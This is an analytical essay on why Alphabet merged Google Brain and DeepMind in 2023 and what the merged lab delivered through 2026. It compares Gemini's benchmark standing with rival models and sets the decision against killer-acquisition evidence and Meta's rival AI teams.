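The best evidence on what owners do with overlapping research comes from the drug industry. Cunningham, Ederer and Ma (2021), in *Killer Acquisitions*, followed 16,015 drug projects that 4,637 firms began between 1989 and 2010. About 22% of the projects came from firms that were bought by another company. The economists counted a project as overlapping if the buyer already had, or was developing, a drug that treated the same disease in the same way. Nearly a quarter of the acquired projects overlapped.

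They then checked, year by year, whether each project had any recorded development, such as a new clinical trial. After the purchase, overlapping projects were 23.4% less likely to show any development than projects whose buyers had nothing similar. The two groups had been developing at similar rates before the purchase, so it's unlikely that buyers were choosing projects already in decline. The gap came mostly from projects that stopped at once and never resumed. It also appeared when the acquired firm had only one drug, so buyers weren't just keeping the best of several.

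Cunningham and colleagues concluded that some buyers wanted to get rid of a future competitor, and estimated that 5.3% to 7.4% of the acquisitions were of this kind. A company that already sells a drug gains less from a similar new one than an independent firm would, because the new drug takes sales from the old. One weakness is that firms rarely announce that they have abandoned a drug, so the researchers usually had to infer it from inactivity.

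The study shows that owners often stop one of two overlapping projects, but mainly when they face little competition and have a comfortable market position to protect. That is evidence against the claim that strong rivals force them to do so. Cunningham and colleagues split the projects by how many competing drugs were already on the market. Where there were few, an overlapping project was about 36% less likely to be developed than a comparable acquired project without overlap. Where there were more, the difference was too small to distinguish from chance.

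Alphabet had something similar to protect, since a good chatbot might take users from its search engine. But that risk would have discouraged it from releasing a chatbot from either lab, so it gives no reason to prefer one lab to two. Google also kept DeepMind running for nine years after buying it, which a buyer wouldn't do if it wanted to shut the project down.

AI labs also depend more on keeping their staff than drug projects do. Only 22% of the inventors at the acquired drug firms eventually worked for the buyer, and those who did became no more productive. A drug company that wants to remove a competing drug doesn't need the inventors, because it keeps the patents. An AI lab's most valuable knowledge is largely in its researchers' heads, and if the owner closed the lab, many of them would probably take it to a competitor. Merging the lab with another one gives the owner a better chance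 of keeping the researchers.

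## Why Alphabet merged the labs in April 2023

Alphabet tolerated two labs building large language models for more than a year, then merged the labs within five months of OpenAI's release of ChatGPT. It has never published the documents behind the decision, so any account of its reasons has to rely on the order of events and on what the participants have said, in some cases three years later.

### From ChatGPT to Gemini

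ChatGPT came out on 30 November 2022, and Google's executives quickly saw it as a threat to their search engine. Google earns much of its money when people click on the advertisements beside search results, and people who get a complete answer from a chatbot have less reason to click. Pichai held a series of meetings on AI strategy in December. Grant and Metz of The New York Times, who had obtained a memo and an audio recording, reported that he had moved people from research, Trust and Safety (the department that deals with harmful content) and other departments to work on new AI products. They were to do this work until a big conference, probably in May.

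Google also turned to its founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, who met with executives to discuss strategy, according to Tabahriti's *Google called on cofounders Larry Page and Sergey Brin in ChatGPT fightback*. The press called Google's response a "code red". Pichai later denied declaring one, according to Briefly's *Google is now the best at AI*, but the reported measures were drastic. The Decoder, citing Bloomberg, described a plan to add generative AI (software that produces text, images and other content) within a few months to every major Google service with more than a billion users.

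These measures were meant to get products out quickly, and they left Brain and DeepMind as separate labs. Alba and Love explain that in February Alphabet said in its quarterly results that from 2023 it would count DeepMind among its corporate costs instead of its "Other Bets", because its other businesses were now using DeepMind's technology. DeepMind therefore lost part of its separate status in Alphabet's accounts two months before the merger, although some reports in April still called it an "other bet".

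On 14 March OpenAI released a much stronger model, GPT-4. A week later Google opened its own chatbot, Bard, to a small group of users, mostly in the United States and Britain. By then Brain and DeepMind had probably started working on a model together. Oriol Vinyals, who became a leader of Gemini, said in 2026 that he believed the work began in early 2023. He said this in The Transcript Desk's *Gemini co-leads on project origins and what's next*, an edited transcript of his conversation with Dean, Kavukcuoglu and Noam Shazeer.

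An article from the time in The Information, a technology news site, supports his account. It was headlined *Alphabet's Google and DeepMind Pause Grudges, Join Forces to Chase OpenAI*. According to the summary in The Decoder's *Gemini*, the work had begun in the preceding weeks, after Bard failed to keep up with ChatGPT. The labs were planning a model with a trillion parameters and expected to train it on tens of thousands of Google's TPU chips, possibly for months. PaLM, about half that size, had used about 6,000. Brain and DeepMind had each wanted to build its own competitor to GPT-4, but this required so much computing power that, in the words of a person familiar with the situation, they had "little choice but to work together". Dean, then Google's most senior AI research executive, was writing code for the project himself.

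### The announcement

The two labs already shared one big project when Pichai announced the merger on 20 April. Hassabis, who was to run the merged lab, had clearly gained power, but it is harder to say whether Dean had. Pichai called Chief Scientist an "elevated role" and had Dean report directly to him, while two people familiar with the change told Alba and Love that Dean was moving out of management and would no longer oversee large teams. Both descriptions can be true, because Dean gave up the organisation he had been running but got the technical leadership of the model he wanted Google to build.

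Pichai and Hassabis moved only the Brain team out of Google Research. James Manyika took over the rest, including responsible AI, and combined it with the technology and society teams he already ran. Little of this work requires training a frontier model. Responsible AI stayed outside the new lab even though the announcement repeatedly promises to build AI responsibly. Hassabis added Eli Collins to his leadership team as vice-president of product, so the new lab had a senior product executive from the start.

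### Doubts about the merger

Patel (2023) said in *Inside Google's big AI shuffle*, a July podcast interview with Hassabis, that Hassabis had to manage a culture clash between two very different labs. Hassabis agreed that the cultures and the jobs had been quite different. He said that under the terms of the 2014 sale, DeepMind was supposed to pursue general AI and use AI to speed up science. But it also had a group that worked with Google's product teams and had contributed to hundreds of launches, mostly without publicity, so he thought DeepMind was less remote from the rest of the company than it looked.

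According to Ynetnews' *AI wars*, which drew on The Information, the labs had also been hostile to each other for years, and most of their disagreements were about ethical oversight. Neither Hassabis's answer about product launches nor the need to share chips would settle such disagreements.

Distance was also a problem. Gizmodo noted that the two staffs were thousands of miles apart, and London is eight hours ahead of California. Dean admitted in the 2026 conversation that large teams in both places are "never a recipe for easy collaboration", though he thought Google had handled it very well. The distance also disrupted Hassabis's routine of keeping the hours around midnight for thinking. A Fast Company profile reports that his video meetings now often ran past midnight, and that he still missed his old routine some 18 months after the merger.

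The worry about DeepMind's independence was more serious. Silicon UK thought the merger might end DeepMind's existence as an independent unit in Britain. A commenter on *DeepMind and Google Brain are merging*, a post on the forum LessWrong, took the words "Sundar is announcing" in Hassabis's note to his staff as a sign that neither Hassabis nor DeepMind had chosen the merger.

Patel raised much the same suspicion with Hassabis, asking how he had reacted when Pichai told him what was going to happen. Hassabis said the merger had instead come out of discussions between Pichai and the leaders of the various groups about how mature the technology had become, what products it made possible and what resources they would need to combine. He also expected running a lab inside Google to be much like running one inside Alphabet, because DeepMind already worked closely with Google's product teams.

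That is a reasonable answer about daily work, but it doesn't say who would win if the lab and the company disagreed. DeepMind's original separation was useful mainly because it gave Hassabis some ability to refuse. *Unravelling the infinite mysteries of physics*, The Spectator's review of Sebastian Mallaby's history of DeepMind, gives a less friendly account, in which Pichai demanded after ChatGPT that DeepMind start building a large language model. That can't be quite right, because DeepMind had published Gopher, a large language model, a year earlier. Pichai may have demanded that DeepMind make language models its main business, which would be a large change for a lab that also wanted to do science.

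### How far to trust the participants

The fullest account of the merger comes from people who ran the merged project. All four guests in the 2026 conversation were working on Gemini, and the host also worked at Google DeepMind, so none of them had much reason to suggest that two labs might have done better. Shazeer argued that such a large model needs pooled people and compute, but he was not at Google when the decision was made. He had left in 2021 to found the chatbot company Character.AI and returned in 2024.

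The transcript includes one short exchange twice, first as an opening clip, with different speakers named each time. In one version Vinyals jokes that Gemini's name refers to his twins, and in the other Shazeer does. The longer statements appear only once, so their attributions are probably right, but the transcript is weak evidence of who said a particular sentence.

Dean's memo is the most interesting evidence and the hardest to check, because no public copy has turned up. He told Latent Space that it was one page long and in the later conversation called it half a page, a minor difference that suggests he was speaking from memory. He said Google should probably release it.

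He made the same complaint about divided efforts in both interviews. In July 2024 he told Fortune (2024) that merging the labs gave Google "a better set of ideas to build on" and let it pool its compute for one large effort. So he didn't invent this reason in 2026, but the 2024 interview also took place after the merger and after Google had released Gemini.

Dean and Vinyals now have somewhat less reason to defend Google's choices. Dean left in August 2026 to start a company with his long-time colleague Sanjay Ghemawat, and SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers chips and AI, lists Vinyals among those joining them. But Dean and Vinyals are not fully independent of Google, because it is a founding investor in the new company, as Pichai and Hassabis announced in *The next chapter of our AI momentum*.

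The anonymous source in The Information is in some ways a better witness on compute than Dean, because that person gave the same reason before the merger, when nobody knew whether Gemini would work.

### Four explanations

At least four explanations are plausible. Alphabet may have been responding to pressure from OpenAI. It may have had too few chips and people to build two very large models. It may have wanted more control over DeepMind. Or the research may have changed, as Kavukcuoglu thinks. He said that AI research used to be more academic, and that exploration mattered more than team structure. By the time of Gemini, each project had become a major operation with many researchers, which required focus instead of several parallel attempts.

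More than one of these explanations could be true, but each would have led an observer in 2022 to expect a merger at a different time or in a different form.

| Explanation | When a merger should come | What it should look like |
|---|---|---|
| Pressure from OpenAI | Soon after OpenAI pulls ahead in public | Whatever gets a strong product out fastest |
| A fixed pool of compute and staff | When both labs want a model too large to train twice | One big model, with unrelated research left alone |
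| Control over DeepMind | When DeepMind resists Google or asks for more freedom | DeepMind under Google's managers, with or without Brain |
| Research as a large operation | Gradually, as projects grow, whatever rivals do | One chain of command for big models, with exploratory work kept apart |

The timing is the strongest evidence that pressure from OpenAI led to the merger. Brain and DeepMind had been duplicating work since at least 2021, but Alphabet kept them separate until 141 days after ChatGPT's release. Hassabis told Patel that this timeline was correct but that the connection was "more indirect". In his view, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all had language models of roughly equal ability, and the surprise was how much the public wanted to use one. Even so, this was pressure from a rival, because OpenAI had shown that demand was large and that it could meet that demand first.

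The pressure on Alphabet to move quickly explains the merger only when combined with the shortage of compute. Alphabet could instead have told the two labs to race, or backed one lab's models and let the other do something else. At first it did roughly the latter, since Bard started out on a version of LaMDA, which came from Google's side.

The chip shortage explains the joint model well. Splitting the chips equally would have delayed each lab's rival to GPT-4 by about five months if compute was growing fivefold a year, and Google was already behind. But the shortage depended on Alphabet being in a hurry. The company had the money to buy more chips, and it could have trained one lab's model and then the other's. The main drawback of either plan would have been delay, which Alphabet had been willing to accept before ChatGPT.

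However, Brain and DeepMind had already agreed to build Gemini together before Alphabet merged them. They no longer planned to train two huge models, so the problem The Information described was already being solved while they were still separate organisations. Dean's memo is limited as evidence in the same way, because he credits it with starting the Gemini project, which was a smaller step than combining two labs under one chief executive.

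Saving compute could still have been a reason for the full merger, because two labs that share one final training run can keep duplicating each other's experiments. Dean complained that the teams weren't really collaborating. But closer coordination might have fixed that without a merger, and Alphabet tried it for only a few weeks or months.

Kavukcuoglu's explanation fits this last step better. A joint project between two labs has two sets of managers, so if the labs building Gemini couldn't settle an argument about data or staffing, they would have had to take it to Pichai. That would explain why Hassabis asked his staff in April for simpler decisions. He told Patel something similar three months later, saying that Google had always let many flowers bloom but that it was now time to streamline. The explanation also fits the division of Google Research, because the more exploratory fields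 stayed outside the new lab.

The need for a large, focused operation to train large models doesn't explain why the merger happened in April 2023, since PaLM and Gopher were already large operations in 2022. It also doesn't show that Google needed exactly one lab. Shazeer said that one unified team was better than five small, fragmented ones, and Dean agreed that one definitive model was better than five. Few people would dispute that, but Alphabet's real alternative was two large labs, each with thousands of chips and a good record. A company with enough compute could run a focused operation in each lab, so this explanation also depends on the shortage of compute.

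The events give the least support to the explanation that Alphabet merged the labs to control DeepMind, although they don't rule it out. Hassabis and Pichai were in tension as early as 2017, according to the *Book review* of Mallaby's history, but Alphabet did not merge the labs when it refused DeepMind more independence in 2021. When it did merge them, it put DeepMind's chief executive in charge and took Brain's leader out of management. A company trying to control a subsidiary would not usually give it the larger share of power.

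Control may have made the merger more attractive to Pichai, but it doesn't explain why he combined DeepMind with another lab. Alphabet didn't need Brain to gain control of DeepMind. It had already changed DeepMind's place in its accounts, and it could have moved the lab into Google as a separate division. Pichai may have promoted Hassabis in return for his cooperation, so that Pichai got a lab that answered to Google and worked on its products, and Hassabis got a bigger lab. That exchange would produce nearly the same organisation chart as the other explanations.

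Most likely, OpenAI's success determined the timing of the merger, the shortage of compute led the labs to build one model together, and the difficulty of running such a large project across two organisations led Alphabet to merge them. The public record isn't enough to separate OpenAI's influence from that of the compute shortage, because OpenAI caused much of the shortage. Brain and DeepMind both wanted a huge model at that time because GPT-4, or the prospect of it, had set the standard.

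Dean probably wrote his memo in 2022 or very early in 2023, since he says DeepMind was working on models such as Chinchilla and Flamingo at the time, and Gemini began in early 2023. If he wrote it before ChatGPT came out, Alphabet had already heard the argument about divided compute and did not act on it until it felt threatened by a rival. If he wrote it in January 2023, the memo may have been part of the reaction to OpenAI, and there would be no evidence that anyone senior at Google thought two labs were too many until a competitor was ahead.

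## What the merged lab delivered and lost, 2023–2026

The merged lab released its first Gemini models in December 2023. Since then Google has twice had the strongest AI model in the world for a few weeks, fallen about seven months behind, and caught up again. Three of the four researchers who were leading Gemini in May 2026 had left the company by August.

### Gemini against its rivals

AI models are hard to compare over three years because tests that separate good models from bad ones soon become too easy. Epoch AI therefore combines scores from many tests into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, scores 130 on it, and OpenAI's GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 150. The best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, so a model 7 points behind the leader is about six months behind.

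The table uses Epoch AI's scores and dates to compare each of Google's main releases with the highest-scoring rival already out that day.

| Released | Google's model | Score | Best rival at the time | Score | Google's position |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2023 | Gemini 1.0 Pro | 116.9 | GPT-4 | 126.2 | 9.3 behind |
| May 2024 | Gemini 1.5 Pro | 127.2 | GPT-4o | 128.8 | 1.6 behind |
| September 2024 | Gemini 1.5 Pro (update) | 132.7 | o1-mini | 136.6 | 4.0 behind |
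| February 2025 | Gemini 2.0 Pro | 135.6 | o1 | 142.7 | 7.0 behind |
| March 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 144.6 | o1 | 142.7 | 2.0 ahead |
| June 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro (update) | 145.8 | o3 | 147.1 | 1.2 behind |
| November 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | 153.1 | GPT-5 Pro | 150.3 | 2.8 ahead |
| February 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 154.6 | GPT-5.3 Codex | 156.2 | 1.6 behind |
| May 2026 | Gemini 3.5 Flash | 154.4 | GPT-5.5 Pro | 161.7 | 7.3 behind |
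| July 2026 | Gemini 3.6 Flash | 154.1 | Claude Fable 5 | 162.5 | 8.3 behind |

The first result was weak. Gemini 1.0 Pro scored only two points more than the largest PaLM 2 model and slightly less than OpenAI's cheap GPT-3.5 Turbo. Epoch's table leaves out the larger Gemini Ultra, which Google began selling in February 2024. Including it would probably have narrowed the gap.

By September 2024 Google had the best-scoring model among those that answer straight away. But OpenAI had just released its first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and these put Google behind again. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the overall record at the end of March 2025, and OpenAI's o3 took it back 16 days later. Gemini 3 Pro regained it on 18 November 2025 and lost it to GPT-5.2 Pro after 23 days. Google held the overall record for 39 days in the 31 months between the first Gemini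 and July 2026.

Even those leads were within the margin of error, so it is safer to say that Google tied for the lead twice. Epoch's 90% interval for Gemini 3 Pro runs from 151.3 to 155.1, which overlaps with the interval of 148.9 to 152.5 for GPT-5 Pro, the model it overtook.

Google's best score then stopped rising. Its May and July 2026 releases were Flash models, which are smaller, faster and cheaper than the Pro models, and they only matched the score Gemini 3.1 Pro had reached in February. Customers benefit from getting the same ability at a lower price, but the best rival score rose six points over the same months.

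On 30 September Google announced Gemini 4 Argon as a model for coding, office work and defence against cyberattacks (Kavukcuoglu, 2026, *Gemini 4 Argon*). Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, put it at 166 on Epoch's index, more than 11 points above Gemini 3.1 Pro. This score tied it with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, behind Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, and brought Google closer to the frontier than it had been since February.

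On the index run by Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, which uses a different scale, Argon scored 53, level with GPT-6 Astra and up from 30 for Gemini 3.1 Pro (*Gemini 4 Argon*, 2026). Argon used about 62,000 output tokens per task, against 27,000 for Astra, and cost more per task than Astra without its launch discount. The blogger thezvi, in a piece also titled *Gemini 4 Argon*, called the model a substantial advance for Google but still preferred the models from OpenAI and Anthropic.

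Google released Gemini 4 Carbon four weeks later. Kavukcuoglu (2026), in *Gemini 4 Carbon*, called it Google's strongest model, and independent tests supported this. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) ranked it first on the fifth version of the company's index with 59 points, although Claude Opus 5.5 was better at coding and several models were better at office work. Tom's Hardware's *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (2026) put its lead over Opus 5.5 at one point and called the launch a comeback after a year of irregular releases.

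The mid-priced Neon followed in November and came third on the index with 61, according to Google's *Introducing Gemini 4 Neon*. It also came first in Artificial Analysis' coding ranking with 58.6 points, but Carbon had scored higher there in October and come second. By November, the ranking used newer versions of some of its tests. The ranks are informative for the week in which Artificial Analysis published them, but scores from different months can't be compared, so these results don't show that Neon is better than Carbon.

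Google also gave Argon and Carbon only to selected users at first. *Google unveils long-awaited Gemini 4* (Mills, 2026) reported that Argon went to a small group of cybersecurity partners. Neon was the first of the three to reach paying subscribers and outside developers on the day it was announced, so for several weeks after Google recovered in the rankings, most of its customers could not use the models behind the recovery.

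### One lab in two places

When Pichai created Google DeepMind in 2023, he moved only Brain out of Google Research, and other researchers there continued to build models. In April 2024 he moved those teams to Google DeepMind too. In a published note to employees, he said this would put the most compute-intensive model building in one place and give product divisions a single point of contact when they wanted a model. He also moved the responsible AI teams, which he had kept out of the lab a year earlier, so that they could work closer to the people building the models.

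The merged lab also became a large part of Google's product business. In October 2024 Pichai gave Google DeepMind the team behind the Gemini chatbot app, led by Sissie Hsiao. According to Mobile World Live's *Google moves Gemini AI team to DeepMind*, he expected the move to improve feedback between the teams and get new models into the app faster. By August 2026 the lab also had the teams that serve outside developers, and Pichai and Hassabis said the app had more than 950 million monthly users.

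The Brain and DeepMind staffs kept working on separate continents after the merger, according to *Google shifts AI power to California in race against Anthropic, OpenAI*, a Bloomberg report carried by the Straits Times in August 2026. People familiar with the matter said this had complicated decisions and frustrated researchers in both places. Two offices eight hours apart share no working hours if both work from nine to five, so someone has to work outside those hours whenever the two need to talk.

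It also wasn't clear who was in charge of Gemini. Hassabis, the chief executive in London, handed management of Gemini to his deputies soon after starting the project in 2023, according to *Google's DeepMind shakeup reflects drive to make Gemini an AI leader*, a Reuters report in The Indian Express. Dean and Vinyals were the technical leads, and Shazeer joined them after he returned in 2024. Kavukcuoglu had taken over model development by mid-2025.

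Sergey Brin, who had no executive title, also used his influence as a co-founder to steer resources towards work he favoured, such as getting AI systems to improve themselves. An employee told Bloomberg that Brin and Pichai were regularly on the floor in Mountain View where people worked on Gemini, and that Hassabis was rarely there.

Two of the Reuters sources said that disagreements among Gemini's many project leaders and a shortage of compute left coding and other important areas with too few resources. Building a single model may be part of the cause. Logan Kilpatrick, a Google DeepMind employee, told the Gemini leads in their May conversation, transcribed by The Transcript Desk, that he was surprised by how hard it is to add an ability to one model, because the model often gets worse at something else. When Brain and DeepMind built separate models, a team that cared about coding could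 make a model good at coding, but in a joint model it has to win out over everyone with other priorities.

Merging the labs didn't end the contest for chips either. Google Cloud, which rents computing to other companies, needs the same TPUs as Google DeepMind, and Reuters reported tension between the two over how to share them. Google leaders expected Kavukcuoglu's promotion to help. He is also Google's chief AI architect, responsible for putting Gemini into the company's products, so he has a reason to care about both sides. Dean had rightly complained that compute was fragmented, but Brain and DeepMind were only two of the groups that wanted the chips.

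Google had begun gathering Gemini's leaders in California well before August 2026. Kavukcuoglu, who came from DeepMind, moved there from London after he was appointed chief AI architect in 2025, and he runs the lab from the town where Brain was based. Reuters dates his move to 2025 and Bloomberg to 2026. Sebastian Borgeaud, a Chinchilla researcher who now leads an important coding project, also moved.

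Distance probably slowed the work, but it can't fully explain the bad months of 2026. London and California were just as far apart when Gemini took the record in March 2025, and Hassabis, Dean and Vinyals were still at the lab when it did so again that November.

### The summer of 2026

In April, after Anthropic previewed a powerful model called Claude Mythos, Brin urged hundreds of Google DeepMind employees to move faster. Google had planned to release its next flagship model in June but, according to The Indian Express, delayed it by two months after internal tests showed that it still trailed rivals in areas such as coding.

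Well-known researchers started to leave while the model was late. Shazeer went to OpenAI in June, less than two years after Google had paid billions of dollars to hire him and his team. John Jumper, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry with Hassabis, announced the same week that he was joining Anthropic. David Silver had already left DeepMind to found a company.

On 5 August Google announced that Hassabis would stop running the lab day to day. He became its chair and Alphabet's chief scientist, and remained head of Isomorphic Labs, a drug discovery company that came out of DeepMind. Kavukcuoglu took over the lab as a senior vice president reporting to Pichai. Dean, Vinyals, Sanjay Ghemawat and Quoc Le, a founding member of Brain, left to start Discovery Loop, a company that Alphabet is helping to fund. Alphabet's shares fell 4%. Constantin (2026) noted in *Google moved its AI power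 to California. Kavukcuoglu now holds it* that by the next day there were two competing explanations of why Hassabis had stepped back.

Google presented the change as Hassabis's choice. Pichai wrote that the two had long discussed a role that would let Hassabis concentrate on the future of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that roughly matches people at most intellectual work. Hassabis wrote that AGI felt close and that he wanted time to influence what happened next. Pichai mentioned areas where the lab needed to improve, but neither man mentioned a delayed model. Google told Bloomberg that London was still an important centre for its AI work.

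People inside the company described the moves as less voluntary. Reuters reported, in another story carried by The Indian Express, that some people who had worked with Hassabis thought he often put science ahead of making money for Google. Three people said he had made winning a Nobel Prize a business objective for DeepMind. His allies at Google denied that he neglected the business. One source said Google Cloud leaders were pleased to see Kavukcuoglu take over. Alphabet didn't explain what caused the moves or why they all happened at once.

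Hassabis told his staff that the Gemini models had been in good hands with Kavukcuoglu and the other leads "for a while", and Reuters's sources also said that he had stopped managing Gemini long before. If so, he wasn't the main cause of the late model, and replacing him couldn't do much to fix it. Kavukcuoglu had been overseeing model development for more than a year when Google promoted him, so he was in charge of it during both the delay and the recovery.

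On 6 August Hassabis and Kavukcuoglu told the whole lab that several nontechnical teams would move out of Google DeepMind into Google's corporate structure and that daily work would stay the same, according to the Reuters sources. Since 2023 Pichai had been moving Google teams in the other direction. Reuters called the changes a further erosion of DeepMind's autonomy, and the new title fits that description, since Kavukcuoglu is a senior vice president of Google and his predecessor was a chief executive. Some staff worried that the lab was losing its protection from commercial demands. Google declined to answer questions about their concerns.

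SemiAnalysis was harsher that month, writing that Gemini was finished and that DeepMind was no longer a frontier lab. Google's researchers pinned the report up at their desks for motivation. Within three months they were demanding a retraction, according to Morris in *«ديب مايند»: نماذجنا للذكاء الاصطناعي تطور نفسها*, the Arabic version of a Financial Times interview with Kavukcuoglu.

The August reorganisation can't have contributed much to the recovery, because Google announced Argon only eight weeks later and a frontier model takes longer than that to make. Kavukcuoglu told the Financial Times in late November that the lab had made the right investments six or seven months before, which would be around May, and had not suddenly become good. Mint reported that he attributed the faster pace to AI systems that help develop their successors, though nobody outside Google can check how much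 they contributed.

He also called departures like these very common in AI and said they had not affected the lab's work. It's too early to test that claim. Shazeer was at Google until June, and Dean and Vinyals until August, so all three probably contributed a good deal to the autumn models. If losing them has hurt Google, the effect should show in the generation after Gemini 4.

Money may matter more than any of them. In July, Alphabet raised its planned capital spending for 2026 from $190bn to about $205bn (Mathur, 2026, *Google DeepMind chief says AI models are now helping build better AI*). That month Pichai told analysts Google would keep building to relieve the shortage of TPUs. An owner that can spend this much can recover from a bad year in a way most companies with a single lab could not.

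### How much variety survived

Google DeepMind still works on many things. In November 2026, the models listed on its website included Veo for video, Lyria for music, Genie for interactive worlds, a version of Gemini for robots and the freely downloadable Gemma models. Reuters reported that under Hassabis the lab pursued a wider range of research than its rivals.

Two labs provided parallel teams working on the same problem, and most of this variety is of a different kind. A perfect music generator wouldn't make a robot controller redundant, so the teams behind them aren't parallel. Gemma doesn't compete with Gemini either. The strongest version of Gemma 4 in Epoch's table, from April 2026, scored 142.4, about 12 points below Gemini 3.1 Pro.

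Veo is a partial exception, because it overlaps with Gemini Omni, a newer model that can also generate and edit video. Kavukcuoglu said in the May conversation that Omni came from training the abilities of Gemini and Veo together. He hoped that a model with a better understanding of text would also be better at simulating the physical world. Google was still offering both in November, but here too the lab is moving towards one model that does everything, and if Omni succeeds, it will have little reason to keep a separate video model.

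The lab now has many models but few independently developed ways of training them. Vinyals said that Google makes each new Flash model by distillation, which means training it to imitate a larger model. When he and Dean first tried this at Brain, they trained 50 models on 300 million images, with each model specializing in a group of categories such as cars or wild animals, and then trained one model to imitate them all. That model was much more accurate than one trained directly on the images.

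He said one excellent teacher model is now enough. Using only one saves a lot of compute, but a mistake in the large model's training recipe is likely to reach the small model too, so a Flash model gives Google little protection against a bad Pro model.

Two labs can't combine half-trained models, but with the older method Alphabet could have trained one small model from two finished large ones in 2023, and perhaps still could. This wouldn't save any compute on the large models, and compute was the difficulty at the time, but it would let Alphabet keep some of what each team had learned without choosing between them.

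Researchers inside the lab disagree less openly than Brain and DeepMind did when they published conflicting recipes. The four Gemini leads couldn't think of much when asked what they disagreed about. Shazeer said that "reality is a great way to get people to agree", meaning that experiments usually decide. Dean said that many people run small experiments and present the results, and that the leads look for ways to combine the promising ones. He thought this was the best way to use limited compute.

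This sounds different from the Reuters account of quarrelling project leaders. The four were speaking on Google's own show, and three months later two of them left together to start a company, so they had reasons to be polite. Both descriptions may still be accurate, because people can agree about what an experiment showed and fight over who gets computing chips.

Small experiments use little compute and are a fairly reliable way to choose between ideas, but they favour ideas that work quickly and fit the current design. Kavukcuoglu gave the example of Dean, who had long wanted a more flexible and fluid kind of model than the ones Google builds. Kavukcuoglu said that nobody disagreed with the goal, and that the current systems' results had shown the present path was right. But the current design has had years of tuning and enormous training runs, so its good results are only weak evidence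 about an alternative that has had neither.

Before the merger, an idea that one lab doubted, such as mixture-of-experts models, could find support at the other. Today the supporters of a rejected idea have no second lab at Google to take it to. They can take it to a start-up or a competitor, which became a very attractive option in 2026.

The departures in August probably further narrowed the lab's research. Three of the Reuters sources said that staff under some of the leaders who left had unusual freedom to do research unrelated to training Gemini. Google didn't immediately say what would happen to their teams and projects. Kavukcuoglu said in November that reaching the frontier is "priority zero", which is a reasonable priority for Google but gives researchers with different ideas little reason to expect support.

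### The Google that didn't merge

In the two years after the merger, the lab went from far behind GPT-4 to slightly ahead of every rival. But Google also bought far more chips in those years, brought back Shazeer, and learned from what its competitors published or released. Gemini's record can't show whether the merger was a good decision, because nobody knows how Google would have done if it had kept Brain and DeepMind apart.

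Other companies caught up without merging labs. Elon Musk founded xAI in 2023, and its Grok 4 scored 146.9 on Epoch's index in July 2025, within a point of OpenAI's best model. If a new company could do that in about two years, Google might have done the same with two separate labs, or with either one alone.

By the earlier arithmetic, splitting the chips equally would have put each lab a little over five months behind, or about 6 points on Epoch's index at 14 points a year. Google's two records had margins of 2.0 and 2.8 points, so neither half-size lab would have set them unless it had found a recipe worth another three or four points. That would be a large advantage for a recipe, but a possible one. The estimate assumes that progress depends only on compute, so it probably overstates how far behind the labs would have fallen.

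In July 2026, with one lab and one main model, Google was about seven months behind. Whatever went wrong that year therefore set it back at least as much as dividing the compute might have. Pooling chips doesn't guarantee that a project goes well, and when it goes badly the company has nothing else to release. For most of 2026, Google competed with Anthropic and OpenAI using a series of Flash models.

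Whether a second lab would have helped depends on why the flagship was late. The chip shortage and Google's slow release process would have held back both labs, and a second lab would have made the shortage worse. But the neglect of coding came from the priorities of a particular group of people, and the leaders of another lab might well have chosen differently. Reuters's sources blamed all three causes without saying how much each one mattered.

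The merger's effect on the staff is just as hard to judge. It left one top job where there had been two, and Dean gave up his in 2023. If Alphabet had kept Brain separate, he might still be running it, or he might have left earlier because it had too few chips. He and Vinyals stayed for more than three years after the merger, long enough to build three generations of Gemini, so it didn't drive them out immediately. By the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic could offer researchers frontier work and shares in companies that were about to go public, which would have been as tempting if the labs had stayed separate.

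## Rival AI teams at Meta, Amazon and Chinese technology firms

After 2022, Meta, Amazon, Tencent, ByteDance and Alibaba were trying to catch up with the same competitors as Google, and each reorganised its AI teams at least once. If strong rivals make it untenable for a company to keep a second frontier team, the same pattern should appear at these companies. Only Meta shows it as clearly as Google does. Tencent merged two of its model departments in July 2026 while another of its teams was training its own model.

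### Meta

Fundamental AI Research (FAIR), the lab that Meta founded in 2013 when it was still called Facebook, had two groups training large language models in 2022. One built OPT, whose largest version had 175 billion parameters, the same as GPT-3, and was trained on about 180 billion tokens, or only about one per parameter. The other, in Paris, thought that a smaller model could do as well, and trained LLaMA with roughly the same ratio of tokens to parameters as Chinchilla. The two groups' disagreement resembled the one between the PaLM and Chinchilla teams.

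According to Maginative's *Meta AI's Internal Struggle Over Resources and Talent Retention*, Meta's Paris group felt that the OPT group was getting more than its share of compute. The dispute went up the chain of command, but the resentment remained. Antoine Bordes, who ran FAIR in Paris, resigned a week before Meta released LLaMA in February 2023 because he was worn out by working Californian hours. Researchers from both groups left. Meta then scrapped OPT and assigned members of both groups to Llama 2.

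These were parallel teams, and Meta chose between them within about a year of OPT's publication. The second group, in Paris, was useful because its recipe became the basis of the company's models. A single group might have developed the same recipe, since DeepMind published the Chinchilla result in March 2022 and OPT's developers could have used it for their next model. At most, the Paris group probably saved Meta some months.

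Meta lost researchers over the rivalry between its AI teams. Slashdot's *Inside Meta's AI Drama* reports that more than half of LLaMA's 14 authors left within the year, and two of them co-founded Mistral, a French competitor. The account comes from unnamed people with direct knowledge, and people who leave after a quarrel may overstate its importance. AI researchers also had many other job offers in 2023, so some would have left even without a dispute.

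In the month Meta released LLaMA, its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, announced a generative AI group reporting to Chris Cox, the chief product officer. *Where Is Meta’s Generative Play?* blames the company's slow start partly on a shortage of chips and partly on how often the available ones went to individual researchers' pet projects. Luan made a similar complaint about Brain. The new group took over the Llama models, and for the next two years FAIR concentrated on longer-term research.

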